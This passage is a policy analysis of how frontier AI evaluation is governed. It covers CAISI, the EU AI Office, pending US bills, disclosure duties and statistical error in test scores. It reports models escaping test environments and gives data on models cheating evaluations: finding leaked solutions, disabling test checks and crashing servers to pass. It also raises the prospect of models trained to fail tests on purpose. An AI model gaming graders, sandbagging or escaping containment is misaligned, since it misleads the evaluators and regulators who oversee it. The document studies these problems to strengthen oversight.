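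Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office's first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

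By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. It was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not announced a fine or an evaluation of either company's models. The first four months therefore show how the office gathers information, but not yet how it tests a model or whether its testers can stay neutral in a case that may end in a penalty.

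On balance, the cases are better evidence for a legal right to information than for separating testers from regulators. Supporters of separation could point out that both companies disclosed the incidents themselves and now face investigation, which may make other companies more cautious about what they tell a regulator. But no one knows what the companies would have told a tester who could not fine them. What they volunteered was not enough, and a body like CAISI would have had to rely on it, while the AI Office could insist on more.

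Regulators that can punish companies also face disputes about jurisdiction. The AI Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape before release. The UK institute could investigate the same escape, with the company's consent, without first deciding whether anyone had broken the law.

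### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026) in June 2026. The bill would turn CAISI from a body that only evaluates into one that also supervises other evaluators. CAISI would keep testing American and foreign models and supporting voluntary standards, with up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It would also run a licensing system for *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private companies or other groups that would audit AI developers.

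CAISI's director would write the rules for these auditors, covering their conflicts of interest, their funding and the minimum content of an audit. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The director could license the applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate.

Each developer that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed auditor. The auditor could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. It would check whether the developer was following its published safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. CAISI would receive the auditor's report and could order an extra audit, for instance after a surprising finding or a safety incident.

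CAISI could refer a case to the US attorney general but could not punish violations itself. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction or a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could also sue if they had opted in to receive the reports. But the draft is unclear about who makes referrals. One section lets CAISI refer matters, while another allows an auditor to refer a violation "on the Director's own initiative".

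Licensing auditors is an enforcement function, so CAISI would become their regulator. Its power to order extra audits would also give it a small enforcement role over developers, which it has never had. It still could not fine Heron's maker or stop the company from selling Heron.

### Where CAISI's roles would meet

The draft's central standard combines technical findings with the kind of judgement that legislators and regulators usually make. Auditors would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will, in specified ways, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Heron's score of 12 out of 20 would be only one input. The auditor would also have to weigh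 the chance of a disastrous attack against Heron's value to millions of programmers, and CAISI would have to decide whether the auditor's method for doing so was adequate.

CAISI's own tests could also put an auditor out of business, because the draft requires the director to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation. Suppose an auditor reports that Heron's safeguards are adequate, and CAISI's testers then get past them in an afternoon. The auditor could lose its licence, so auditors would have reason to copy CAISI's methods even when they knew of better ones. The result would also embarrass CAISI, because its own licensing staff had approved the auditor's plan.

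CAISI's roles as evaluator and regulator would also overlap when companies share information. Like H.R. 9363, the draft forbids governments to regulate a developer's activity using information the developer gave CAISI about it. But the same section directs CAISI to refer matters arising from audits to the attorney general. If an audit report counts as information that a company has given CAISI, the two provisions conflict. A court would probably uphold the referral power, since it would otherwise be almost useless. Heron's engineers would then be unsure what happens to a doubt they mention to CAISI's testers, because the draft does not require CAISI to keep its testers separate from its licensing staff.

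### Capture and untested methods

The draft's supporters argue that developers are currently "grading their own homework". The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compared independent verification to a crash test and stressed that CAISI, not the company, would set the level of acceptable risk. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described industry complaints about the auditing and data-sharing requirements.

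One danger is capture, in which an auditor comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check. Under the draft, each developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Only a handful of companies build frontier models at scale, so an auditor that lost one client might lose a fifth of its market. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

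The draft would require auditors to disclose their funding and certify that they have no conflicts of interest. This would help against hidden ties, but developers could still hire a different auditor if they disliked the results. CAISI could reduce the pressure this puts on auditors by assigning them to developers and paying the auditors from a common levy, but the draft does not provide for this.

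The draft would also protect auditors from most lawsuits. If Heron caused a catastrophe, victims could sue its auditor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be necessary, because few firms would become auditors if a single disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection removes one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful, and leaves CAISI's threat to revoke a licence as almost the only check.

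The other danger is that the methods are not ready. To license an auditor, CAISI's director would have to find that the applicant's plan was adequate to "ensure" acceptable mitigation, which no existing set of tests can do. The director would have to read the word loosely or license nobody. Developers would have to hire an auditor within a year of the law's enactment, even if CAISI had not licensed any. The scheme would then expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, leaving time for only about four rounds of audits. A temporary scheme is a sensible way to try untested methods, but four rounds would provide little evidence about whether audits prevent rare disasters.

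### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a narrower bill based on the draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The most important change for CAISI is that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the licensing system and write most of the rules, according to the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). CAISI could therefore go on testing models without regulating anyone, although both offices would answer to the Commerce Secretary.

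The bill also deals with several of the draft's problems, and would split the audit in two. Starting a year after enactment, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly check on whether they were following their own safety frameworks. A competent third party with no financial interest in the company could do this without a licence. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed auditor to judge whether the framework was good enough. That requirement would not begin until a year after the under secretary had licensed an auditor with room for clients. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report each year on whether the licensed auditors were still independent of the industry.

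The bill would give the Commerce Secretary explicit power to restrict a model. A licensed auditor that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding, according to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

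A final order would need written reasons and, if the secretary had published relevant test methods, a technical assessment that applied them. These requirements would connect evidence to decisions more clearly than anything the government did in June 2026. But the decision would still be a political appointee's, because the secretary would only have to consult the under secretary and could overrule any advice.

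The summary says this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That rule might not have prevented the controls on Fable 5. The bypass that Amazon reported would probably not have met the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but officials could have cited other grounds, such as Chinese access to the technology.

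The essay on the bill in Policy Gradients argued that private auditors would bring more expertise and capacity than the government has, while the Commerce Department would set the criteria and step in only in an emergency. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objected that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold that brings a developer under the law, but could not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, the office would need a new law to regulate them. The Commerce Secretary would also appoint the under secretary, and the bill sets no fixed term.

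### Compulsory testing at the Department of Energy

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same computing threshold as in the Obernolte bills. Developers would have to take part and, on request, provide the model's code, weights and training data. Anyone who released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

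The bill requires developers to take part in testing but sets no pass mark. If Heron took over the practice network in all 20 attempts, its maker could still release it. This comes close to giving an evaluator a right of access without a veto over release, so the evaluator would not need developers' consent to test their models. The arrangement might not last, because the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Its testers would therefore be helping to design powers that a future regulator might use on the same companies.

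### An industry-funded body

Demis Hassabis has proposed an independent AI standards body modelled on FINRA, which writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their firms and can fine them or expel them from the business. Besides setting standards, a private AI body with the same powers would design the test for Heron, run it and punish Heron's maker for breaking the rules, so assessment and enforcement would not be separate.

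Industry money could pay salaries that the civil service cannot match, but the largest developers might write rules that suited them and burdened smaller rivals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public regulator, supervises FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI equivalent of FINRA would need a similar supervisor, and no American agency now has that job.

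### The arrangements compared

The table covers current practice for the first three bodies and the main provisions of each proposal. The last row assumes that Hassabis's body would have FINRA's powers.

| Arrangement | Develops tests | Runs tests | Decides whether to restrict a model | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI today | CAISI | CAISI, with the developer's consent | The developer, or officials using other laws | Agencies using other laws |
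| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | The institute, with the developer's consent | The developer, or officials using other laws | Regulators using other laws |
| European AI Office | The office and outside experts | The office and outside experts | European Commission | European Commission, subject to court review |
| Great American AI Act | Private auditors, with CAISI's approval; CAISI for its own tests | Private auditors and CAISI | The developer, unless a court orders otherwise | Courts, at the request of attorneys general |
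| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors, with the under secretary's approval | Private auditors | The developer, or the Commerce Secretary in an emergency | Courts, at the request of attorneys general |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Department of Energy | The developer, once it has taken part | The federal government, for not taking part |
| Hassabis's proposal | Industry body | Industry body | Industry body, under a public supervisor | Industry body, under a public supervisor |

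### Walls inside one organisation

A government can also put several of these jobs in one organisation and keep the staff separate. It then doesn't have to build two secure laboratories or compete with itself for scarce experts. The AI Office, for example, has separate units for AI safety, for regulation and compliance, and for promoting innovation, though all three report to the same leadership.

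The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 contains the standard American version of such a wall. An employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, except by giving evidence or argument openly in the proceedings. Nor may the investigators supervise the official who presides over the hearing. If CAISI could fine developers after formal hearings, the people who tested Heron could explain their score to the judge in front of the company's lawyers, but could not discuss it with the judge privately.

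The rule has large gaps. It applies only when a statute requires a formal hearing on the record, so it would not have covered the letter that restricted Fable 5. It does not apply to applications for initial licences, so it would not cover a request to release Heron if Congress created a licensing system. It also exempts the heads of an agency. At the Federal Trade Commission, for example, the commissioners vote on whether to bring a case and can later hear the appeal. A Commerce Secretary could likewise order an investigation of Heron and then decide the outcome.

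The Constitution does not fill these gaps. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a doctor objected that a Wisconsin medical board had investigated him and would also decide whether to suspend his licence. The Supreme Court held that combining the two roles does not by itself deny someone a fair hearing. The person has to show a real risk of bias in their case. The Court has been stricter about penalties, holding in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the SEC could not use its own judges to fine people for securities fraud, because defendants had a right to a jury. An American agency modelled on the AI Office might therefore have to ask a court to impose its fines, as the Great American AI Act would require anyway.

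Separating the staff who test a model from those who advise on enforcement also requires enough specialists for both roles. Suppose CAISI has 30 technical staff, six of whom specialise in hacking, and four of the six test Heron. That leaves two to advise the official who will decide the case, but one of them used to work for Heron's maker and can't take part. The remaining specialist must then judge the work of four close colleagues and will probably join them on the next test. If Heron's maker challenges the result, its lawyers will ask whether that specialist was free to say that the four had made a mistake.

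A staff of this size could handle a few contested cases a year. The official deciding a case could borrow experts from a national laboratory or the British institute, and CAISI's testers could appear as witnesses. The staff would probably be too small if every frontier model needed approval, because each release would require testers and separate reviewers in hacking, biology and other fields, often within a few weeks. The Great American AI Act would cause a similar strain, since CAISI would need separate people for testing models, licensing auditors and judging complaints about both.

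Even a well-staffed wall leaves both sides under the same director and budget, which was the weakness of the Atomic Energy Commission's 1961 reorganisation.

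## Duties to publish methods, findings and uses

Outsiders cannot see whether an agency is keeping its research, assessment and enforcement separate. If someone testing Heron for the agency has lunch with the official who will decide whether to restrict it, neither has much reason to mention it. A duty to publish would give companies, journalists and members of Congress something to check, though how much they could learn depends on what the agency has to disclose.

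### Five kinds of disclosure

An evaluation body's *agreements with developers* set out which models it may test and who may see the results. Suppose a new agreement lets CAISI pass Heron's results to the export-control office. Anyone reading the agreement would learn of this possible new use before any tests were run. But an agreement shows only what the two sides have allowed, and CAISI might never pass the results on.

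CAISI's *methods and thresholds* show how it tests models and which scores it treats as important. Publishing them could reveal a drift from measurement towards rule-making. CAISI doesn't need a pass mark to report that Heron succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, so if it adopts a pass mark of 10, somebody probably plans to base a decision on it. Published methods can also reveal whether CAISI is promoting American models by repeatedly choosing tests that suit them.

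An evaluation body's published findings show whether its testers only report measurements or also advise on releases. A complete set of findings would also show whether officials publish bad results about some companies but hide bad results about others.

CAISI's communications with agencies that have enforcement powers show who asked for a test, who saw the result and whether the testers recommended anything. If Commerce officials asked for four tests of one company's models in a month and none of its rivals' models, the company could reasonably suspect that CAISI was gathering evidence for a case against it.

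Finally, a record of the *decisions in which findings were used* would show when a finding led to a restriction on a model, which official imposed it, and the legal authority and evidence for it.

### Why contacts and decisions matter most

Even if CAISI published all its agreements, methods and findings, readers might not be able to tell whether it had become part of a licensing system. Heron's score of 12 out of 20 would be the same whether the developer used it to fix a safeguard or the Commerce Secretary used it to keep Heron off the market. Even a complete CAISI report on Fable 5 would not have shown whether Howard Lutnick read it before he signed the June directive. A log of contacts could show when he received the report, and a statement of reasons could show whether he relied on it.

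Readers can also check the two records against each other. If the log shows that CAISI recommended restricting Heron, but the Commerce Department's reasons mention only the National Security Agency (NSA), a congressional committee can ask why the department left out CAISI's recommendation.

Publishing how the government used a finding is less likely to create new de facto consequences than publishing the finding itself, because the government has already acted.

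The agency that makes a decision must be responsible for recording it, because CAISI may not know what happened to its report. This duty should cover evidence from any source, because otherwise it would not have applied to the Amazon report that led to the controls on Fable 5. It should also cover informal requests, such as the one that led OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

Officials could evade a log by telephoning and not recording the call. This weakness is especially serious when the working relationship is itself informal, like the reporting to a White House office that PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described in November. An organisation chart would not show such an arrangement, and a log would show it only if staff recorded their calls and meetings honestly. The law would therefore need to require honest records and let an inspector general check them.

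### The missing page on testing agreements

The Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By 11 May, the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. Rozen (2026) reports in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that visitors first saw an error message and were later redirected to CAISI's own site. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. Transformer wrote in July that the department had removed the material without explanation.

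The page, since removed, described the agreements but did not reproduce them. In the announcement, NIST wrote that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, but did not say which terms had changed. Readers could not learn from the page whether the export-control office could use the results. Saved copies survive, so the removal hid little. It matters more as evidence that the department could withdraw the official account of CAISI's agreements without giving a reason.

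In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to respond by 1 September with a justification for the removal. The announcement was still missing from NIST's list of CAISI news in early December.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

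Publication has since resumed, but apparently only for Chinese models. After the July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, CAISI published one on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. In early December, NIST listed no assessment of an American model published since the halt.

This does not prove that officials still forbid such reports. CAISI's published assessments in the year before the halt were also about Chinese models, and made up only a handful of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May. Without a duty to publish, outsiders cannot tell whether officials blocked a report or nobody planned to write one.

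US law partly addresses this problem in medicine by requiring researchers to register many clinical trials in a public database, so readers can notice when a trial's results never appear. CAISI could likewise register each evaluation and name the model after its release, even if the results had to stay secret.

Officials can also narrow what a published report covers. Khanna complained, citing press reports, that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. Its 2025 reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking had included them. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to study the subject and publish "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to officials. CAISI may have been short of time, wary of a subject that had brought accusations of being political, or reluctant to annoy China. Publishing a reason for the change would have helped readers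 judge between these explanations.

### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 required a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release, and it was ready by 1 August. Two days later, an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration could have published the framework but chose not to. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

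Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft of the framework in late July and submitted edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Meta was also among the companies due to meet officials on 4 August.

That day, five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, wrote to six senior officials. Their letter, which Warner published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators asked about the standards and legal authority for restricting a model, which officials decided, and what part CAISI played. They also asked what changes officials had told developers, "formally or informally", to make to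 their models, and how the government recorded them. An answer would have covered both the decisions and CAISI's contacts with the people who made them.

On 1 September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It wanted information about the framework, the participating companies and the legal authority, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

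A week later, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. In a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but argued that it had an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They added that Congress needed the text while writing its own rules. The signatories ranged from conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen.

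The campaign had led to no reported release by early December. In October, two Democratic senators asked about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The Office of the National Cyber Director then refused to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

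### Who benefits from the secrecy

The 28 organisations warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of their conversations. A White House official said in August that the government was engaging with "many more" partners than Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not name them.

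A company that knows the procedure can plan for it. Heron's maker could start the government's review while finishing Heron's safeguards, and tell customers when to expect the model. A smaller rival that doesn't know the procedure might promise a launch date before learning about a 30-day wait. Developers of open-weight models have even more at stake, because they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and a staged release to trusted partners makes little sense for them.

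Officials had a good reason to consult the largest developers, which are the most likely to build covered frontier models. There is still a strong case that the consultation gave those developers an unfair advantage in planning. The advantage may matter little to a company whose models are far below the threshold, but the company cannot be sure of that while the threshold is secret. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the edits by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made the text favour those companies. Publishing the procedures would remove most of the planning advantage and let critics check the text for favouritism.

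*Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reports that technology companies as well as policy groups were worried in July about a lack of transparency in the government's review of models.

### Three reasons for secrecy

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation process must stay secret and that national security tests may contain classified information. But according to TechRadar, a spokesperson also told reporters that if something is unclassified, "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That statement gives no reason for withholding unclassified material. There are three better arguments for secrecy, and they support withholding some things much more than others.

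**Developers can train models on published tests.** If CAISI published the weaknesses in its practice network, Heron's maker could train Heron to exploit them. Heron might then succeed in 18 of 20 attempts without being any better at attacking a real network. If the company feared restrictions, it could instead train Heron to fail on the practice network and score 2 out of 20. Both scores would be misleading, so CAISI should keep the tasks secret while it is using them.

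The argument hardly applies to procedures. A developer can't train a model on the fact that testers make 20 attempts, switch off the safeguards and send the results to three agencies. The argument applies somewhat to thresholds, because a developer might aim just below one. In 2022, the US published performance limits for AI chips sold to China. Nvidia then designed a chip, the A800, that fell just below them, and the government tightened the limits the next year. But if Heron's maker stays below a hacking threshold by removing Heron's hacking skills, the threshold has worked. The government could publish a plain description, such as "can take over a small undefended network without help", and keep the exact score classified.

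Published findings can help attackers. If a report includes the prompts that defeat Heron's safeguards, criminals can copy them. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker first and publish later, often after 90 days. A safeguard may take longer to repair, but testers can describe how strong it is without revealing how they defeated it. The UK AI Security Institute did this when it reported how long its experts had needed to find universal jailbreaks.

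An exact threshold might indicate which attacks American networks could not withstand, so there is a case for classifying it. Procedures reveal almost nothing about such weaknesses. Publishing a record that officials have restricted Heron might alert criminals to an unrepaired weakness, but they would probably notice the restriction anyway when Heron disappeared from sale.

**Developers have trade secrets.** CAISI may see Heron's weights, the design of its safeguards and internal test results, and companies will share less if it publishes them. But thresholds and review procedures belong to the government, so trade secrecy is no reason to hide them. It is a concern for records of use, because an entry showing that CAISI sent Commerce a finding about Heron in March could reveal to rivals and investors that Heron exists and may launch soon. Delaying publication of the entry until Heron's release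 would solve most of that problem.

Officials need some privacy to give frank advice, and the Freedom of Information Act often lets agencies withhold such advice. The need for privacy is a good reason not to publish every email between CAISI and the Commerce Department, but a weaker reason to hide that CAISI made a recommendation. In 1993, President Clinton ordered agencies to publicly identify changes they made to draft regulations at the suggestion of the White House's regulatory review office. A similar rule could cover changes to CAISI's reports.

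### A tiered scheme

A law could sort information by the harm that publishing it would do. In the scheme below, the public sees procedures and decisions quickly and findings later or in summary, while overseers with security clearances examine the rest.

| Kind of disclosure | Public promptly | Public later | Cleared overseers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Standard terms, including who may see results | Special terms, after the model's release | Security arrangements |
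| Methods and thresholds | Procedures and plain descriptions of thresholds | Test tasks that CAISI has stopped using | Current tasks and exact classified thresholds |
| Findings | Number of evaluations completed | Model names and summaries at release; details after repairs | Methods of attack and raw test logs |
| Communications with enforcers | Rules on permitted contacts | Log of dates, offices, subjects and recommendations | Full messages |
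| Decisions using findings | Restriction or request, responsible official, legal authority and types of evidence | Fuller reasons | Classified evidence |

Suppose CAISI finishes testing an AI model called Heron on 1 March and sends the result to the Commerce Department on 3 March. On 5 March, the department requires a licence before foreigners can use Heron. The department would have until 19 March to publish the decision, name the legal authority and say whether it had relied on CAISI, the NSA or a private company. The entry for 3 March would appear in CAISI's public log when Heron went on sale, or after six months if it never did. Readers could then see that the department imposed the restriction two days after CAISI sent the result, without learning how to use Heron in an attack.

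The deadlines should run automatically. An official who wanted more time would have to give the overseers a signed, written reason. Otherwise information could stay secret because nobody had decided to release it.

The overseers could be the relevant committees of Congress, the Commerce Department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office. Congress already has some access, because the Export Control Reform Act entitles the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee to request information obtained under the act. The scheme would also give overseers access to CAISI's findings and contacts, without requiring them to know what to ask for.

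A serious weakness of secret oversight is that overseers may be unable to tell the public about the problems they find. In 2011, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government was interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would shock Americans, but secrecy rules stopped them from explaining how. The public learned in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Overseers of AI evaluation with security clearances would need a way to warn the public. The law could require them to state publicly each year whether the public records matched the secret ones, and to list any deadlines that officials had missed.

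A log entry takes a few minutes, but a careful public assessment can take weeks of specialists' time. If CAISI lacked the resources to do everything, it should publish less detailed findings before giving up the log.

### What bills and existing evaluators provide

Withholding test details is harder to defend once the results bind a company, as bank stress tests illustrate. These tests estimate how large banks would fare in a recession. For years, the Federal Reserve published the scenarios and results but not the full models, partly because of concern that banks would arrange their business to suit them. Banks objected that they could not challenge requirements they could not examine, and in 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models too. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that auditors outside a bank need to understand how regulators define violations, and that AI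 needs the same openness.

No statute requires CAISI to publish its findings or contacts. H.R. 9363 would allow its director to publish evaluations but would not require it, and would create no public log of the director's recommendations to the National Security Council. The bill would give CAISI more influence over decisions without making that influence more visible to outsiders. The 2026 Senate bill would restrict CAISI's communications with other agencies but would not require their disclosure. The Great American AI Act would require developers to publish transparency reports, but these could not show what officials had done with CAISI's work.

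The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring a record of decisions, because it would require written reasons for a final order suspending a model. But that duty would cover only orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, so the Act would not require written reasons for a request like the one to OpenAI.

The UK institute publishes some results and leaves others to developers, who describe its tests in the documents they release with their models. This gives the public more technical detail about American models than CAISI has recently provided, but the developers choose much of what appears. The European Commission must share its preliminary findings with a company before fining it, which helps the company but does not by itself inform the public.

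The National Transportation Safety Board must publish its recommendations together with the Secretary of Transportation's replies, which is a stronger duty than any of these arrangements impose. A similar duty for AI evaluation would also have to cover findings, because CAISI can influence a decision without recommending anything.

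## Correcting errors in findings and in their use

Publishing CAISI's findings would help outsiders notice a mistake but would not oblige anyone to correct it. Suppose CAISI follows up its practice-network test by giving Heron 50 separate hacking tasks. Heron solves 30, and the Commerce Department restricts it. The restriction could be a mistake even if everyone acted honestly. The remedy depends on where the mistake occurred.

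### Three kinds of error

A *measurement error* makes the score itself wrong. For example, the grading software may have counted failures as successes, or Heron may have found the answers online. Correcting the error requires rerunning the test or recalculating the score. Heron's maker and other testers are the most likely to notice the error.

An *error of interpretation* occurs when the score is right but the testers draw the wrong conclusion from it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) cites a RAND study in which help from language models did not make plans for biological attacks more viable than plans made with the internet alone. Testers who looked only at the models' answers could have recorded them accurately and still overestimated the danger. To correct this error, they would have to add the comparison with internet-only plans and rewrite their conclusion, since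 running the same test again would not help.

*Misuse* occurs when an official uses a sound finding for a purpose it cannot support. CAISI might test Heron with its safeguards switched off and say so clearly. If an official then cites the score as proof that ordinary customers can break into networks with Heron, CAISI has nothing to correct, so the remedy has to apply to the official's decision.

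### What 30 out of 50 can show

Heron's estimated success rate is 60%, but the 50 tasks are only a sample of the tasks CAISI could have set. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. If testers repeated the exercise many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

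Suppose the government restricts any model that scores above 55%. Heron's interval extends well below 55%, so the result does not establish that its true rate is above the threshold. A model with a true rate of 50% will get the 28 successes needed to cross the threshold about 24% of the time. If the government tested ten such models, it would have a 94% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. A model with a true rate of 60% would also escape restriction about 23% of the time, by getting 27 or fewer successes.

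With 500 tasks, each of these risks would fall to about 1%. But realistic hacking tasks take skilled people a long time to build. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If ten of them depend on the same trick, CAISI has learned less than it would from ten independent tasks, and the interval should be wider.

### Models that cheat

Adding more tasks to an evaluation will not correct an error that pushes every score in the same direction. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers set it up.

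Models have been found to cheat on evaluations in two ways. In *solution contamination*, a model gets information that gives away the answer, for example by finding a walkthrough of a hacking exercise online. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended work. Some models passed coding tests by disabling the checks in them.

The table gives the share of test records in which a model succeeded by cheating. These are minimum figures, because the search may have missed some cases.

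| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Minimum share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are very low, but a few cases can change the outcome when a score is near a threshold. If Heron cheated on three of the 30 tasks it solved, its corrected score would be 27 out of 50, or 54%, and the restriction would not apply.

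Deciding what counts as cheating can be difficult. In the CVE-Bench cases, models crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the assigned flaw. That is a false success if CAISI is testing whether a model can exploit the flaw. But crashing a hospital's server is also harmful, so CAISI should report the ability to crash servers separately instead of discarding those results.

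In response, CAISI decided to run coding tests offline and to limit internet access in hacking tests to software installation and approved websites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It also rewrote confusing instructions. One had forbidden models to look up additional details of a vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to inspect the target software's source code, as human researchers often do. The new instruction lets models inspect the code but still forbids them to look up published analyses of the vulnerability.

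### Comments before a report is final

A finding is easiest to correct before anyone has acted on it. CAISI could send Heron's maker a draft and allow five working days for comments. The company might notice that the testers had used the wrong settings or an old version, or that the draft treated an undefended network as a typical one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) similarly gives agencies time to comment on a draft audit, usually up to 30 days, and usually prints their comments in the final report.

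A company's comments could become negotiations, especially if CAISI needs its consent for the next test. Publishing the comments and CAISI's replies would discourage this. A company might also raise objections to use up time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analyses an OpenAI proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, under which a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. Such a system would need a firm limit on comments.

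### Outside replication

Another laboratory can check a score by repeating the test. Anyone with suitable computers can do this for an open-weight model if CAISI publishes enough of its method. For an unreleased model, the developer has to give the second laboratory access.

Outsiders can sometimes find a mistake by reading an evaluation's records, without rerunning it. The SWE-bench website hosts records of how models attempted its tasks. After someone discovered that models could find solutions in a project's version history, outsiders used these records to work out how much the loophole had affected the published rankings. CAISI learned from other evaluators' records that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they had not. Without those records, readers might have attributed the effects of different test conditions to the models.

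CAISI suggests that evaluators publish records for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest secret. If they can't do that, they can publish the test settings and explain how they looked for cheating. Someone also has to decide what evaluators may leave out. Khan recommends that an adjudicator settle disputes over what developers cut from their safety reports, and that a regulator receive a complete copy in confidence. The same arrangement could apply to CAISI's reports, since an agency that made a mistake has a reason to hide the evidence.

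Replication is good at catching measurement errors but may miss errors of interpretation, because a second laboratory that runs the same unrealistic test will get the same misleading score.

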